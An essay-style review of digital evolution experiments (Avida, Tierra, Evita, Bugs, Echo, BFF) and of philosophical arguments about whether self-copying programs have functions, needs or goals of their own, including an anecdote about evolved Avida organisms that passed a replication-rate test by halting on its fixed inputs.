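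In these experiments, the output of a logic function affects an organism's survival only because Avida checks it and raises the organism's merit. The output doesn't help the organism copy its genome or defend its cell, and no other organism reads it.

However, the rewards do not determine which organisms reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes breeding by a fitness function from natural selection among organisms that compete for limited resources. Avida with rewards combines elements of both. The researcher chooses which outputs to reward, but nobody picks the parents, and an organism can do well without earning the largest reward. This is compatible with the view of Robert Pennock, a co-author of the 2003 paper, who is quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Avida in Discover Magazine* (2005) as calling Avida an instance of evolution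 and not a simulation of it.

The table also doesn't specify how an organism must perform a task. Avida compares the organism's output with its inputs and ignores the code that produced it. According to Ofria and Wilke, all 23 populations evolved different implementations of EQU. These involved between 17 and 43 instructions. The count of 17, which is lower than the hand-written program's, is an underestimate because redundancy in that genome hid some of the instructions involved when Lenski and colleagues disabled them one at a time.

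### Rewards that run out

In the 2003 experiment, performing a function multiplied an organism's merit by the same factor no matter how many organisms performed it. Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, made the rewards exhaustible by tying each of the nine functions to its own resource. Each resource flowed into the world at a constant rate and drained away in proportion to the amount present. Every organism that performed a function used up some of that function's resource and left less for the others.

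Apart from this, the world was as uniform as possible. It had no grid, and each newborn replaced a random member of a population of 3,000. All nine resources had the same inflow within a run, but Chow and colleagues varied that inflow over six orders of magnitude between runs. The organisms reproduce asexually, so the usual test of whether two groups can interbreed does not apply. They therefore defined species as clusters of closely related organisms.

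The most species evolved when resources flowed in at an intermediate rate. When the inflow was very low, performing a function took more processor time than it gained, and the organisms that dominated lived on the basic allowance that every organism received. When the inflow was very high, the resources for the simplest functions could support the whole population, and a single fast-copying species took over. At intermediate rates, an organism did best by using a resource that few others were using. A rare type therefore had an advantage, which shrank as the type became more common.

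One run at an intermediate inflow produced six species, the most that Chow and colleagues saw at any inflow. One species lived on a single resource, another used five, and each of the six consumed more of at least one resource than any other species did. To test whether the community was stable, Chow and colleagues turned mutation off and reintroduced the species in small numbers. Each could invade, and the populations settled at steady sizes.

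The fall in diversity at low inflows may not be general. Chow and colleagues found that diversity peaked at intermediate inflows, but in the simulations for *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, the number of types was close to one when resources were plentiful and kept rising as they became scarcer. In both models, abundant resources reduced diversity.

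When resources can run out, the experimenter no longer fixes the reward for a task. Chow and colleagues chose the nine functions and the inflows, but the reward for performing XOR, for example, also depended on how many other organisms were performing it. The same code could gain an organism more processor time than it used in one generation and less than it used a few hundred generations later, with no change in the rules. A Tierran parasite's prospects depend on its neighbours in much the same way, except that the neighbours supply the code it runs.

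### Stored energy and sleep

Merit is a rate, and an organism cannot save it up. Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007), in *Evolution of an Adaptive Sleep Response in Digital Organisms*, added a store. In their version, completing a task adds units of energy to an organism's account, and the amount in the account determines its speed:

$$\text{metabolic rate}=\frac{\text{energy}}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of instructions an organism can execute before its energy runs out, if it earns no more. The user sets the same $K$ for all organisms. An organism with twice the energy therefore runs twice as fast, but does not get to execute more instructions. At division, parent and daughter each get half the energy. It is disputable whether a number that falls as a program runs amounts to metabolism, but it allows organisms to die without being overwritten.

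Beckmann and colleagues then removed the source of energy in stages. A day lasted 256 updates and a year lasted 500 days. Five simple tasks earned energy only while a resource, the counterpart of sunlight, was present. In the first year it was present all day. Each year after that, it was present for 6.25 per cent less of the day, until there was none and the populations had only their stored energy to use. The organisms had one instruction for sensing the resource, one for reading the time, and four for sleeping. A sleep instruction lasted 10 to 80 processor cycles and used a hundredth of the energy of an ordinary instruction.

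Sleeping was risky, because a sleeper made no progress with its copy and an active neighbour's daughter could overwrite it. To measure this disadvantage, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the sleep instructions with one that did nothing for a single cycle but used the full amount of energy. This useless instruction became significantly more common than the sleep instructions had been, which showed that selection favoured the shorter delay even though sleeping saved energy.

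Even so, organisms in 37 of the 50 runs with a dwindling resource evolved to sleep when it was absent. In one population, when the resource was present for the first 112 updates of the day, as many as 2,111 of the 3,600 cells held a sleeping organism at once. One evolved piece of code was a five-instruction loop that slept, checked for the resource and slept again if there was none.

McKinley, Cheng and colleagues (2008) had expected loops like this, but they report in *Harnessing Digital Evolution* that most populations evolved something they compare to an alarm clock. The organisms adjusted the length of their copying cycle to match the day. They went to sleep shortly before the resource disappeared and woke shortly before it returned, in time to prepare the data for their next tasks.

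Beckmann and colleagues did not reward organisms for sleeping. They supplied the sleep instructions and the timetable, and sleep spread because organisms that slept at the right hours left more copies than those that did not. Lenski and colleagues, by contrast, had directly rewarded organisms for computing EQU. Still, sleeping when the resource is absent is a good policy only because Beckmann and colleagues invented the day and the rewards for tasks.

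### How organisms evaded a test

Avida can also run an organism alone in a test environment to measure how quickly it reproduces. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of surprises from researchers in the field, including one from Ofria that involved such a test. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to separate their robustness to harmful mutations from the benefits of performing tasks. He therefore tried to prevent organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant in the test environment. It eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent, and otherwise returned it to the population.

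Replication rates stayed constant at first and then, to Ofria's confusion, began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The system eliminated only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so a mutant that appeared not to replicate passed the test. In the population, where the inputs were different, it replicated faster than before.

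Lehman and colleagues describe this as "playing dead", but the organisms did not have to represent the test or intend to deceive anyone. A mutation that made copying depend on the input numbers would be enough. Mutants without this dependence revealed their speed in the test and were removed, so the test itself selected for it. Lehman and colleagues do not report how many runs behaved this way or print the evolved code, so their account shows that this can happen but not how readily.

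Ofria first tried drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the population. This helped, but replication rates kept improving because organisms now used the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test without revealing its speed, and could then earn the reward in the population. Ofria finally stopped relying on a single measurement at birth. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and, while the population was running, eliminated any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

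## Evolution without a stated goal

In Avida, the experimenter decides which outputs earn extra processor time. Many artificial-life researchers wanted evolution without preset rewards, because a fitness function rewards only what its author thought of in advance, and the rewards can run out. For example, an organism in the EQU experiment that performs all nine functions has nothing more to gain from tasks. Evolution on Earth has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years without preset rewards.

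Ray also wanted a second instance of evolution to compare with the only one biologists can study. He thought copying, heritable errors and a finite space would be enough to start it.

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) studies the Bugs model, in which the need for resources takes the place of a fitness function. Agents move over a grid that contains 50 small patches of resources. Each agent uses up some resources by existing and more by moving. It dies if its store is empty and reproduces if the store passes a threshold. Nobody scores the agents, but those that find few resources tend to die without offspring.

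Artificial-life researchers often call this kind of fitness "intrinsic" or "endogenous" because it arises from the world and the other agents rather than from a separate scoring routine. Calling fitness intrinsic is a weaker claim than saying that the agents have intrinsic norms, since it concerns which agents reproduce and leaves open whether reproducing is good for them.

### Why Tierra stopped producing novelty

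Tierra has no task and no score, but each run eventually reached a stasis in which only selectively neutral variants appeared, as Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) report in *Open-Ended Evolution*. These variants had different code from their competitors but the same prospects of leaving copies.

Bedau and his co-workers watched this happen in Evita, a simpler relative of Tierra. Evita's programs live on a grid and cannot run each other's code, so a program can do better only by copying itself faster. Most of the important improvements came at the very start of the run. After that, the population drifted among programs that were all very good, and equally good, at copying themselves. In the Bugs model, at least three major innovations appeared in the first fifth of the run, followed by the same kind of drift.

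Evita is imperfect evidence about Tierra, because it excludes the parasites that produced much of Tierra's variety. Bedau and colleagues only conjectured that their result would hold for Tierra too. The separate report of stasis in Tierra itself supports their conjecture.

### Measuring evolutionary activity

New genotypes keep appearing in a stagnant run, so counting them doesn't show whether evolution is still achieving anything. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, use a statistic called evolutionary activity, which measures how long new things last. (The next section takes up its use as evidence of purpose.) The observer first chooses the components to follow, such as genotypes, and gives each one a counter. While component $i$ exists, its activity is

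$$a_i(t)=\sum_{k\le t}\delta_i(k)$$

where $\delta_i(k)$ is 1 if the component exists at time step $k$ and 0 if it does not. The counter has no effect on the run. Diversity, $D(t)$, is the number of components present, and mean activity is the total of their counters divided by $D(t)$:

$$\bar A(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t)$$

But genotypes can also last by luck. If mutation is off and a population has only one genotype, its counter rises by one at every step although nothing is adapting. Bedau and colleagues therefore pair each run with a control called a neutral shadow. Whenever an agent is born in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduces, and whenever an agent dies, a randomly chosen member of the shadow dies. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths as the real run, but no selection for better genotypes.

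Here is an invented example with four genotypes and ten time steps. Each genotype appears at the same moment in both runs.

| Genotype | First step | Last step, real run | Counter at step 10, real run | Last step, shadow | Counter at step 10, shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | still present | 10 | 6 | extinct |
| Q | 4 | still present | 7 | still present | 7 |
| R | 6 | 7 | extinct | still present | 5 |
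| S | 8 | 8 | extinct | still present | 3 |

Mean activity at step 10 is 17/2 = 8.5 in the real run and 15/3 = 5 in the shadow. The difference of 3.5 is the part that might be due to adaptation. Genotype Q's counter of 7 in the real run is no evidence of success, because a genotype in the shadow also reached 7 by chance. Only P had a higher counter than every genotype in the shadow.

Real runs supply enough data to compare whole distributions of counters. Bedau and colleagues find the value at which a count is equally likely to have come from either run, and set a narrow window, from $a_0$ to $a_1$, around it. New activity is then

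$$A_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1}a_i(t)$$

This measure identifies components that have just lasted long enough to suggest they are adaptive. If it stays positive, such components are still appearing.

### Which systems fell into which class

Bedau and colleagues applied these statistics to Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland. Echo's agents collect letters of an alphabet as resources and copy themselves when they have enough to duplicate their chromosomes. Whether two agents fight, trade or mate depends on how strings in their chromosomes match. For comparison, the team used two records of fossil families, one covering 7,111 families of all kinds and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. They found three classes of long-term behaviour.

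| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Echo with extreme mutation rates, or with few interactions and low taxes; all of Echo's shadows |
| 2, bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation, frequent interactions and higher taxes |
| 3, unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

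A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink towards zero as time goes on. Diversity that grew as the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would never stop growing. Because the definition refers to an infinite future, classifying any real run requires extrapolating from finite data.

The comparison with fossils is looser than it appears in the table. Echo's components are genotypes, while the fossil components are families, and a system can fall into different classes at different levels. The fossil record also has no shadow, but Bedau and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one because a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving fossils. They acknowledge that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which could exaggerate the growth in diversity.

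According to Taylor and colleagues, two artificial systems later reached class 3: Alastair Channon's Geb and a computational ecosystem by Pichler. In Geb, selection comes from the other agents rather than from a written fitness function, and the agents evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic each other. Geb also passed Channon's stricter version of the test, but he reported that the evolving behaviours became harder to make out by eye. One difficulty with the measure, then, is that a run can meet the statistical standard for endless adaptation even when an observer cannot tell what the new adaptations are.

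Bedau and colleagues think that Evita and Bugs leveled off, while the biosphere did not, because organisms in nature keep creating niches for other organisms. They think that just enlarging the models would not reproduce this. But they also raise the possibility that life on Earth is in an early phase that will end, since the fossil curve resembles the early part of the Bugs curve, before the population had used up its opportunities.

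### Tierra on a network

Ray tried to restart evolution in Tierra with a richer environment and more complex organisms. His *Digital-Organic Analogies* argues that most of the growth in complexity on Earth came in a few major transitions, the best known being the Cambrian explosion, when large many-celled animals diversified rapidly. According to *Evolution of Complexity*, the networked version of Tierra was built around a digital version of this transition. A program with one thread (a single line of execution) corresponds to a single-celled organism, and a program with several threads corresponds to a many-celled one.

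Earlier experiments had shown that threads could multiply. The ancestor in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* used two threads, each copying half of the genome, and evolution raised the number to the maximum allowed. But these threads all did the same job, whereas an animal is complex because its cells do different jobs.

In *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, Ray and Hart (1999) began with a program whose threads ran different parts of its code. It grew into a form with ten "cells", two for reproduction and eight for sensing. Its descendants lived on a network of real computers and could use data about conditions on that network to look for processor time elsewhere, whereas the original Tierra had simply handed out slices of it.

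The experiment put differentiated organisms under natural selection, but it did not show differentiation evolving from nothing, because the seed program already had both tissues. Taylor and colleagues list Tierra, which they describe as having reached stasis, but not the networked version. Their list covers only systems discussed at the York workshop.

### What counts as open-ended

Taylor and colleagues describe a workshop held in York in July 2015. Participants loosely defined open-ended evolution as evolution that continually produces novel organisms rather than settling into a state after which nothing fundamentally new occurs. They could not agree on a much more precise definition, and concluded that there are several kinds of open-endedness. They also distinguished its observable signs, which they called hallmarks, from the mechanisms that might produce it.

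One group of hallmarks involves new adaptations, such as new traits, new kinds of entity, or changes in the ability to evolve. The most demanding example is a continuing series of major transitions, in which organisms combine into larger organisms that reproduce as wholes. The other group involves growing complexity, either of the most complex organisms or of the interactions between them. A single instance of any hallmark is not enough.

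Some participants argued that no finite system could satisfy the most demanding hallmark, because each major transition makes individuals larger and populations smaller, until only one individual is left. David Ackley proposed asking whether a system is indefinitely scalable. If its novelty or complexity reaches a ceiling, adding memory or enlarging the population should raise the ceiling, and this should be repeatable without redesigning the system. Experimenters can't prove that either, but they can test it one step at a time.

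The definitions allow a stated goal. Channon gave the example of strings of bits under a rule that favours longer strings. The rule is an explicit goal, and new adaptations continue for as long as the strings can grow. Channon thought new adaptations alone were too easy to produce, so he also asked for a sustained increase in accumulated adaptive success. A method called novelty search is similar, since its selection rule directly rewards behaviour that differs from what came before. Evita, by contrast, has no stated goal and produces little lasting novelty.

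Later work revised the scheme in small ways. A version of the statistical test divides class 3 according to whether diversity, mean activity or both are unbounded. After two more workshops, *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) offered a simpler set of categories.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra, Avida and Evita all start with a self-copying program written by a person. The main experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts instead with $2^{17}$ (131,072) programs of 64 random bytes each. There is no fitness function, and the system never adds or removes a program.

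The programs use a language called BFF, an extension of the minimal language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions. They move two pointers along a tape, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops. Program and data share the tape, so a program can rewrite itself while it runs.

In each round, or epoch, the system takes programs in random pairs. It joins each pair into a 128-byte tape, runs the tape up to a fixed limit, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. Usually little of interest happens. But if the first program copies itself over the second, the result is

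$$S+F\rightarrow 2S$$

where $S$ is the replicator and $F$, for "food", is whatever the second program used to be. One replicator from these runs is a palindrome. It copies itself backwards, which makes no difference to the result.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detect a takeover with a measure they call high-order entropy, which is the information per byte expected from the byte frequencies alone, minus the information per byte left after compression. Random bytes score about 8 − 8 = 0, because a compressor cannot shorten them. A soup of copies of one program whose byte frequencies give 5 bits per byte scores close to 5, because the copies compress to almost nothing. The team also gave each byte an invisible label that travels with it when a program copies it. In one run, they used these labels to trace the first replicator to around epoch 2,355. When replicators took over, the number of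 different labels collapsed as the entropy score jumped.

They then ran controls, with 1,000 runs of each type:

| Starting soup and conditions | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with mutation | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random programs, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

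The short runs show that the starting programs rarely included a replicator ready to spread. The runs without mutation show that programs can produce one by editing themselves and each other. A new replicator may still fail to spread, since even the hand-written one usually failed to take over within 128 epochs. Half the time, a new replicator is the second program in its pair, and the first may destroy it.

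Replicators also arose in a version of the language Forth and on an emulated Z80, a real 8-bit processor. Nearly all the Forth runs made the transition to replicators within 1,000 epochs. On the Z80, one kind of replicator often displaced another. The first kinds copied themselves through the stack, a temporary store, and later ones used instructions that copy whole blocks of memory.

Replicators never arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest one the team could write took 60 bytes. A variant that allows a 25-byte replicator also produced none, even after billions of executions. When the team planted a replicator in either language, it often took over quickly. So both languages can sustain replicators, but random programs are very unlikely to become one. Leaving out the fitness function does not guarantee that evolution will begin, and the designer's choice of language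 makes a large difference.

### How much the interactions contribute

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly through self-modification and interaction. Some of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. In 2024 they could detect a replicator only after it had taken over, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, test individual programs directly. They run a program beside random bytes, then run the resulting second half beside new random bytes, and so on for five generations. They count the program as a replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes agree across enough of several such chains.

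This let them compare BFF with processes in which programs never meet:

| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interactions in BFF | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, bytes as frequent as those BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| New random programs, half the bytes instructions on average | 450,000 |
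| Mutation of one byte in 200, all values equally likely | 950 million |
| Mutation of one byte in 200, with a distribution tuned to BFF | 1.9 million |

Blind mutation finds a replicator sooner than interaction does when it uses the right distribution of bytes. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search. However, they used knowledge of the language to choose the best distributions. Without that knowledge, mutation at a rate similar to that of BFF's own changes is far slower than interaction.

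Replicators still need interaction to spread. A program that never meets another cannot overwrite it, so a replicator found by mutation alone stays a single program. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that combined copied pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators no longer took over, but they still appeared, only somewhat more slowly at the strictest limits that permitted copying. The first replicator can arise by accident, but the spread of its descendants depends on how they and the other programs affect each other.

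### A larger ecology

Other researchers have returned to the Bugs model's approach with far more computing power. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated worlds of up to about a million grid cells, with populations of over 60,000 agents. Each agent has a small neural network, which it passes to its offspring with random changes. The agents receive no reward and do not learn during their lives.

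The agents have to find water, energy and biomass. Every action uses water and energy, and an agent that runs short loses health and may die. To reproduce, an agent must gather enough biomass to supply its child. In some experiments it can also kill other agents and eat what they were carrying.

Agents with a compass evolved to make long trips inland for resources and return to the water, and agents with vision became better at foraging and attacking. These behaviours were more reliable in larger worlds, and some appeared only in large enough ones. Bejjani and colleagues did not use a score that rewarded going inland or attacking, but they did decide that water would matter, where it would lie and how demanding a journey would be. Inland trips are a good solution for agents under those conditions.

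### From no stated goal to the organisms' own goals

Even if designers give the organisms no goal, whatever the organisms pursue is not necessarily their own, because the designers in all these experiments still fixed many conditions that affect what succeeds. In BFF, people chose the length of the programs, how they meet and the limit on each run, and they let one program erase another. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a single long tape and started both pointers in the same place as execution, trivial replicators without loops rapidly took over. Starting one pointer some distance away allowed looping replicators to arise.

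But as with Tierra, fixing the laws of a world does not make every norm in it derived. Bacteria can have norms of their own even though they did not choose the laws of chemistry.

The inference fails for a different reason. A population can lack a stated goal because it has no goals at all, as the neutral shadow population shows. It has births, deaths, inheritance and mutation, and nobody has given its members a goal. They have no goals of their own either, because every parent and every victim is picked at random and nothing about a member affects what happens to it.

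Unlike a member of the shadow, a replicator in BFF has code that causes more copies of it to exist. This difference may be where an argument for intrinsic norms should start. But the Forth soup contains a one-byte replicator that only copies itself onto the next program. If spreading by its own effects were enough to give a program a goal, that byte would have one.

A stated goal doesn't rule out intrinsic norms, either. Farmers have bred dairy cows to explicit targets for milk, but starvation is still bad for a cow whatever her yield. By the same reasoning, the rewards in Avida don't by themselves show that its organisms have no good of their own.

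## The case that digital organisms have needs

Arguments that digital organisms have needs start from the fact that these programs copy themselves. Some writers conclude that the programs are alive, and others that selection has given functions to parts of their code. Both conclusions are easier to defend than the claim that a program has a good of its own.

### Ray's claim to have made life

Ray built Tierra "to synthesize rather than simulate life". *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray 1995) distinguishes the two by what the data in the computer represent. In a simulation the data represent something else, such as a population of mosquitoes or trees, while in what Ray calls an instantiation they represent only themselves. A Tierran program isn't a model of any bacterium, so the question for Ray is whether it is a living thing of its own kind, not whether it models one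 accurately.

His definition of life requires self-replication and open-ended evolution. This excludes most evolutionary simulations, because the simulator does the copying, and computer viruses, because they cannot evolve.

Tierra's later stasis makes this definition awkward for Ray. If every run eventually stopped producing new kinds of organism, Tierra may not have been capable of open-ended evolution, and by Ray's own standard its programs might not be alive. Bedau and Packard (1992) ran into the same difficulty in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* when they proposed that a system contains living individuals only if it keeps absorbing useful genetic novelty. Mules can still count as alive under this proposal because, although they cannot evolve, they come from a biosphere that does. But Bedau and Packard admit that the proposal fails for an ecosystem that has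 stabilised and stopped evolving, because its organisms would still be "merrily living".

A program's needs, if it has any, don't depend on whether evolution around it is open-ended. A program in a stagnant Tierra run copies itself in much the same way as its ancestors did when the run was still producing parasites and cheaters, so if those ancestors needed processor time, it does too.

By 1995 Ray had suggested a second, looser test, which was to draw up a long list of properties unique to life and ask whether a system has a genuine instance of any of them. His examples were self-replication, evolution, flocking and consciousness. He suggested this test because he could imagine a machine intelligent and conscious enough to join a debate about the nature of life as an equal. The machine would meet neither half of his definition, yet he didn't feel he could deny that the process inside it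 was alive. Tierra passes the looser test easily, but so might a screensaver of flocking dots, and few people would think that the dots need anything. Ray himself thought that whether to call such systems living was a semantic question.

Robert Pennock, an Avida researcher, argues in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) that the system is an instance of evolution. He argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits another, and that practical considerations determine which properties are relevant. Tierra and Avida can therefore simulate organic evolution in one sense and be instances of evolution in another. They leave out the chemistry of cells, for example, but their programs really vary, inherit and compete. Evolution seems to be more like addition, which a computer really performs, than like a storm, which it only models.

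Talbott (2008) is less impressed, and in *Digital Evolution?* describes digital organisms as "supposedly living, evolving computer code". "Supposedly" is reasonable before "living" but harder to justify before "evolving", because researchers can read the programs' code and follow each mutation down a line of descent.

Pennock's analysis doesn't take us far towards needs, though. If practical considerations decide whether Tierra counts as an instance or a simulation, that classification cannot be the basis of an intrinsic norm, which has to hold whatever anybody's purposes are. An argument for needs has to rest on facts that stay the same in every context, such as the fact that some programs left more copies than others because of what their code did. (Margaret Boden's reply to Ray, that such programs have no metabolism, belongs to the next section.)

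### From selection to function

Selection can support a claim about norms in five steps:

1. A stretch of code has a certain effect.
2. Because of that effect, programs with the code left more copies than programs without it.
3. Today's programs therefore have the code because of its effect.
4. So the code is *for* that effect.
5. Code that is for an effect can fail to produce it, so there is a standard that it can fall short of.

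The first three steps are ordinary causal claims. The fourth is the historical account of function that Millikan and Neander defend. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, by the biologist Francisco Ayala (1970), takes a similar view. It argues that natural selection, though mechanistic, accounts for structures directed to ends, and that biologists cannot do without explanations that mention those ends. Past copying explains why the code is there now, so such explanations don't require the future to cause the present.

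Ray wrote the copy loop in the ancestral Tierran program, so at the start of a run the loop is for copying only because he meant it to be. But copying errors soon produce daughters with broken loops, and these leave no copies unless they can run a neighbour's code. After some generations, working loops are common partly because the broken ones died out. By then the loop has a selected function as well as a designed one, though there is no exact moment when it acquires the selected one. The unrolled loop in the 36-instruction program is a clearer case of selected function, since Ray never wrote it. It presumably spread because it uses less processor time to copy.

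If a mutation replaces the copying instructions in one of these loops, so that the loop still runs but copies nothing, the historical account counts it as defective, just as a diseased heart is, because it descends from loops that copied. The account also distinguishes functions from side effects. The ancestor's loop copies parasites too, but no host ever left more descendants by copying a parasite, so copying parasites is a side effect and not the loop's function.

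Selected functions also don't always match what the researcher wants. Ofria tried to stop Avida organisms from evolving faster replication by building a test to eliminate fast mutants. The code that spread made organisms stop replicating when they received the test inputs. Its selected function was to get fast mutants past the test, so that function did not come from Ofria's intention.

The blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice* disputes the fourth step. It accepts as fact that a trait spread under selection, but says anything more "is about us and our way of describing". It argues that philosophers pick out one aspect of an organism as its point, and that this choice creates the appearance of purpose. The post allows that talk of purpose is probably harmless in most cases, as long as nobody draws philosophical conclusions from it.

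Digital organisms help answer part of this objection. Besides using an unrolled loop, the 36-instruction program claims extra memory to get more processor time. To find out which of these made the program successful, an experimenter could build one version with only the loop and another with only the extra memory, and run each against the original. Which effect selection favoured therefore doesn't depend on how anyone describes the program. But these competitions would show only what caused the program to spread, not that it *ought* to spread, and the post's objection to that claim still stands.

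### Bedau and Packard's strategic bugs

Bedau and Packard tried to connect selection with benefit in a simple model whose organisms they called strategic bugs. The model is an early relative of the Bugs model described above and has the same kind of rules for death and reproduction. The bugs live on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where lumps of food appear at random places. A bug can distinguish four levels of food in its own cell and in each of the four cells next to it, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible situations. Its genome is mostly a table that specifies one move for each situation, from standing still to travelling 15 cells in one of 16 directions. Offspring inherit the table with random changes.

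A bug uses 10 units of food each time step and another 10 for each cell it travels, and it can eat at most 50 units at once. A move of four cells therefore uses as much food as a bug can eat at once. Bedau and Packard counted how often bugs used each entry in their tables, which was an early form of the activity statistic. They reasoned that an entry that bugs kept using for many generations must on average bring in more food than it used, or it would have disappeared.

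Bedau and Packard call behaviour functional if it is beneficial, whatever its cause, and telic, or goal-directed, if it occurs *because* it is beneficial. If a new mutation sends a bug towards food, the move is functional at once, but it becomes telic only when later bugs make it because it fed their ancestors. A harmful entry might survive for a while in a bug whose other entries are good, but they think this cannot explain why an entry stays in use for far longer than a generation.

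This argument doesn't require the bugs to have minds. A bug has only one response to each situation and isn't aware that food benefits it, so Bedau and Packard call finding food a non-conscious goal. They place the bug's behaviour at the opposite end of a spectrum from conscious deliberation. To have a mental kind of purpose, a bug would have to form explicit goals and, within its own lifetime, work out sub-goals as its circumstances changed. The existing bugs' purposes develop over many generations.

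The argument depends on what "beneficial" means. Bedau and Packard treat an organism's ability to survive and reproduce as an objective criterion of its welfare, and say that in their model welfare is "no more and no less than this". They leave out pleasure and the satisfaction of desires to keep the model simple, not because they think no organism could have them.

This criterion gives sensible results in Tierra. It implies that losing processor time is bad for a program that could otherwise have copied itself. It also implies that a parasite is badly off when a hyper-parasite takes over its processor, because the parasite then stops copying itself.

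But the activity statistic cannot show that the criterion is right. Bedau and Packard suggest applying similar counts to chemical soups, to cellular automata (grids of cells that change by a fixed rule) and to scientific articles, with each citation counting as a use. An article that people cite for decades would have a high count, although being cited does not benefit the article. Bedau and Packard accept that persistent use is a sign of purpose only where the persistence has some value, and that whether it does remains an open question for some systems. The counts measure persistence through use, so its value has to be established separately.

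By Ray's definition the bugs are not alive, because their tables specify only movements and the simulator does the copying. Bedau and Packard still attribute welfare to them.

### Purpose and the first replicator

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the researchers behind BFF, has argued more recently that purpose appears with replication. The idea has some appeal. In a soup of random programs, changing one byte usually does no harm, because the program wasn't doing anything in particular. After replicators have taken over, changing a byte can stop a program from copying itself. We would naturally call that program broken, and a thing can be broken only if it is supposed to do something.

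If Bedau and Packard are right, however, purpose appears slightly later than replication. The first replicator arises by accident, so its code isn't there because it copies. If another program destroys it before it spreads, the historical account doesn't count this as a failure, because no earlier copying had given the code a function. Its descendants, by contrast, have the copying code only because it worked in their ancestors. Selection also requires rivals that copy less well, so a soup with one replicator that always copies itself perfectly might contain a lot of replication but little selection among replicators.

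A defender of the original claim could reply that a broken program is broken whether or not it has ancestors, and that a program's purpose doesn't depend on its history. This is reasonable, but the defender then gives up the argument from selection and has to explain why copying is the standard for the first replicator. Many random programs also have regular effects, such as filling part of their neighbour with zeros, and nobody says they are supposed to.

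### Whether the program needs to copy

Suppose that the copy loop is for copying. Does the program then need to copy, either to continue existing or for its own good?

A program doesn't have to copy itself to continue existing. The copy loop builds a separate program and doesn't repair the one running it. In Avida, reproduction can even kill the parent, because its offspring sometimes replaces it.

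The case for a need must therefore rest on what is good for the program, but survival and reproduction can require different things. The artificial-life researcher Olaf Witkowski and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel write in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024) that reproduction and homeostasis, the maintenance of a stable internal state, suggest different standards of well-being that might conflict. Bedau and Packard's criterion mentions both survival and reproduction, but doesn't settle which matters more when an organism can have only one.

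Selection eliminates any lineage that fails to replicate, whether or not replication is good for the programs themselves. Ray calls self-replication evolution's "ultimate imperative", which misleadingly suggests that the programs are under orders to replicate.

Another approach, from cybernetics, ignores selection and looks for goals in a system's behaviour. On this view, a system is directed towards a state if it tends to return there after a disturbance. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of a mammal's kidneys and muscles, which together keep the blood at about 90 per cent water. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom when pushed in any direction, and nobody thinks it has a goal.

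Philosophers have tried to exclude the marble with further conditions, and Bedau finds a counterexample to each. One condition is that at least two independent forces must restore the state. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets it, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Another is that people must take an interest in the state the system returns to. Bedau replies that undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and that caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal. He traces these failures to the attempt to define goals without mentioning value.

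In Tierra, births keep pushing the soup above its memory threshold, and the reaper keeps bringing it back down. The soup returns to the same level much as the blood does, but it would be strange to say that the soup needs to be about 80 per cent full. If Bedau is right, a program's tendency to go on copying, however persistent, is no better evidence of a need than the soup's return to that level.

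The argument from selection also has to establish value, and here it has a gap. The sentence "the loop is common because copying was good for the programs that had it" explains just as much if we replace "was good for" with "made more of". If "good for" means only "made more of", then the one-byte Forth replicator has a welfare too. So might some crystals, since Bedau and Packard mention clay crystallites as a population to which their measure could perhaps apply. If "good for" means something more, selection doesn't establish that anything is good for a Tierran program in that sense.

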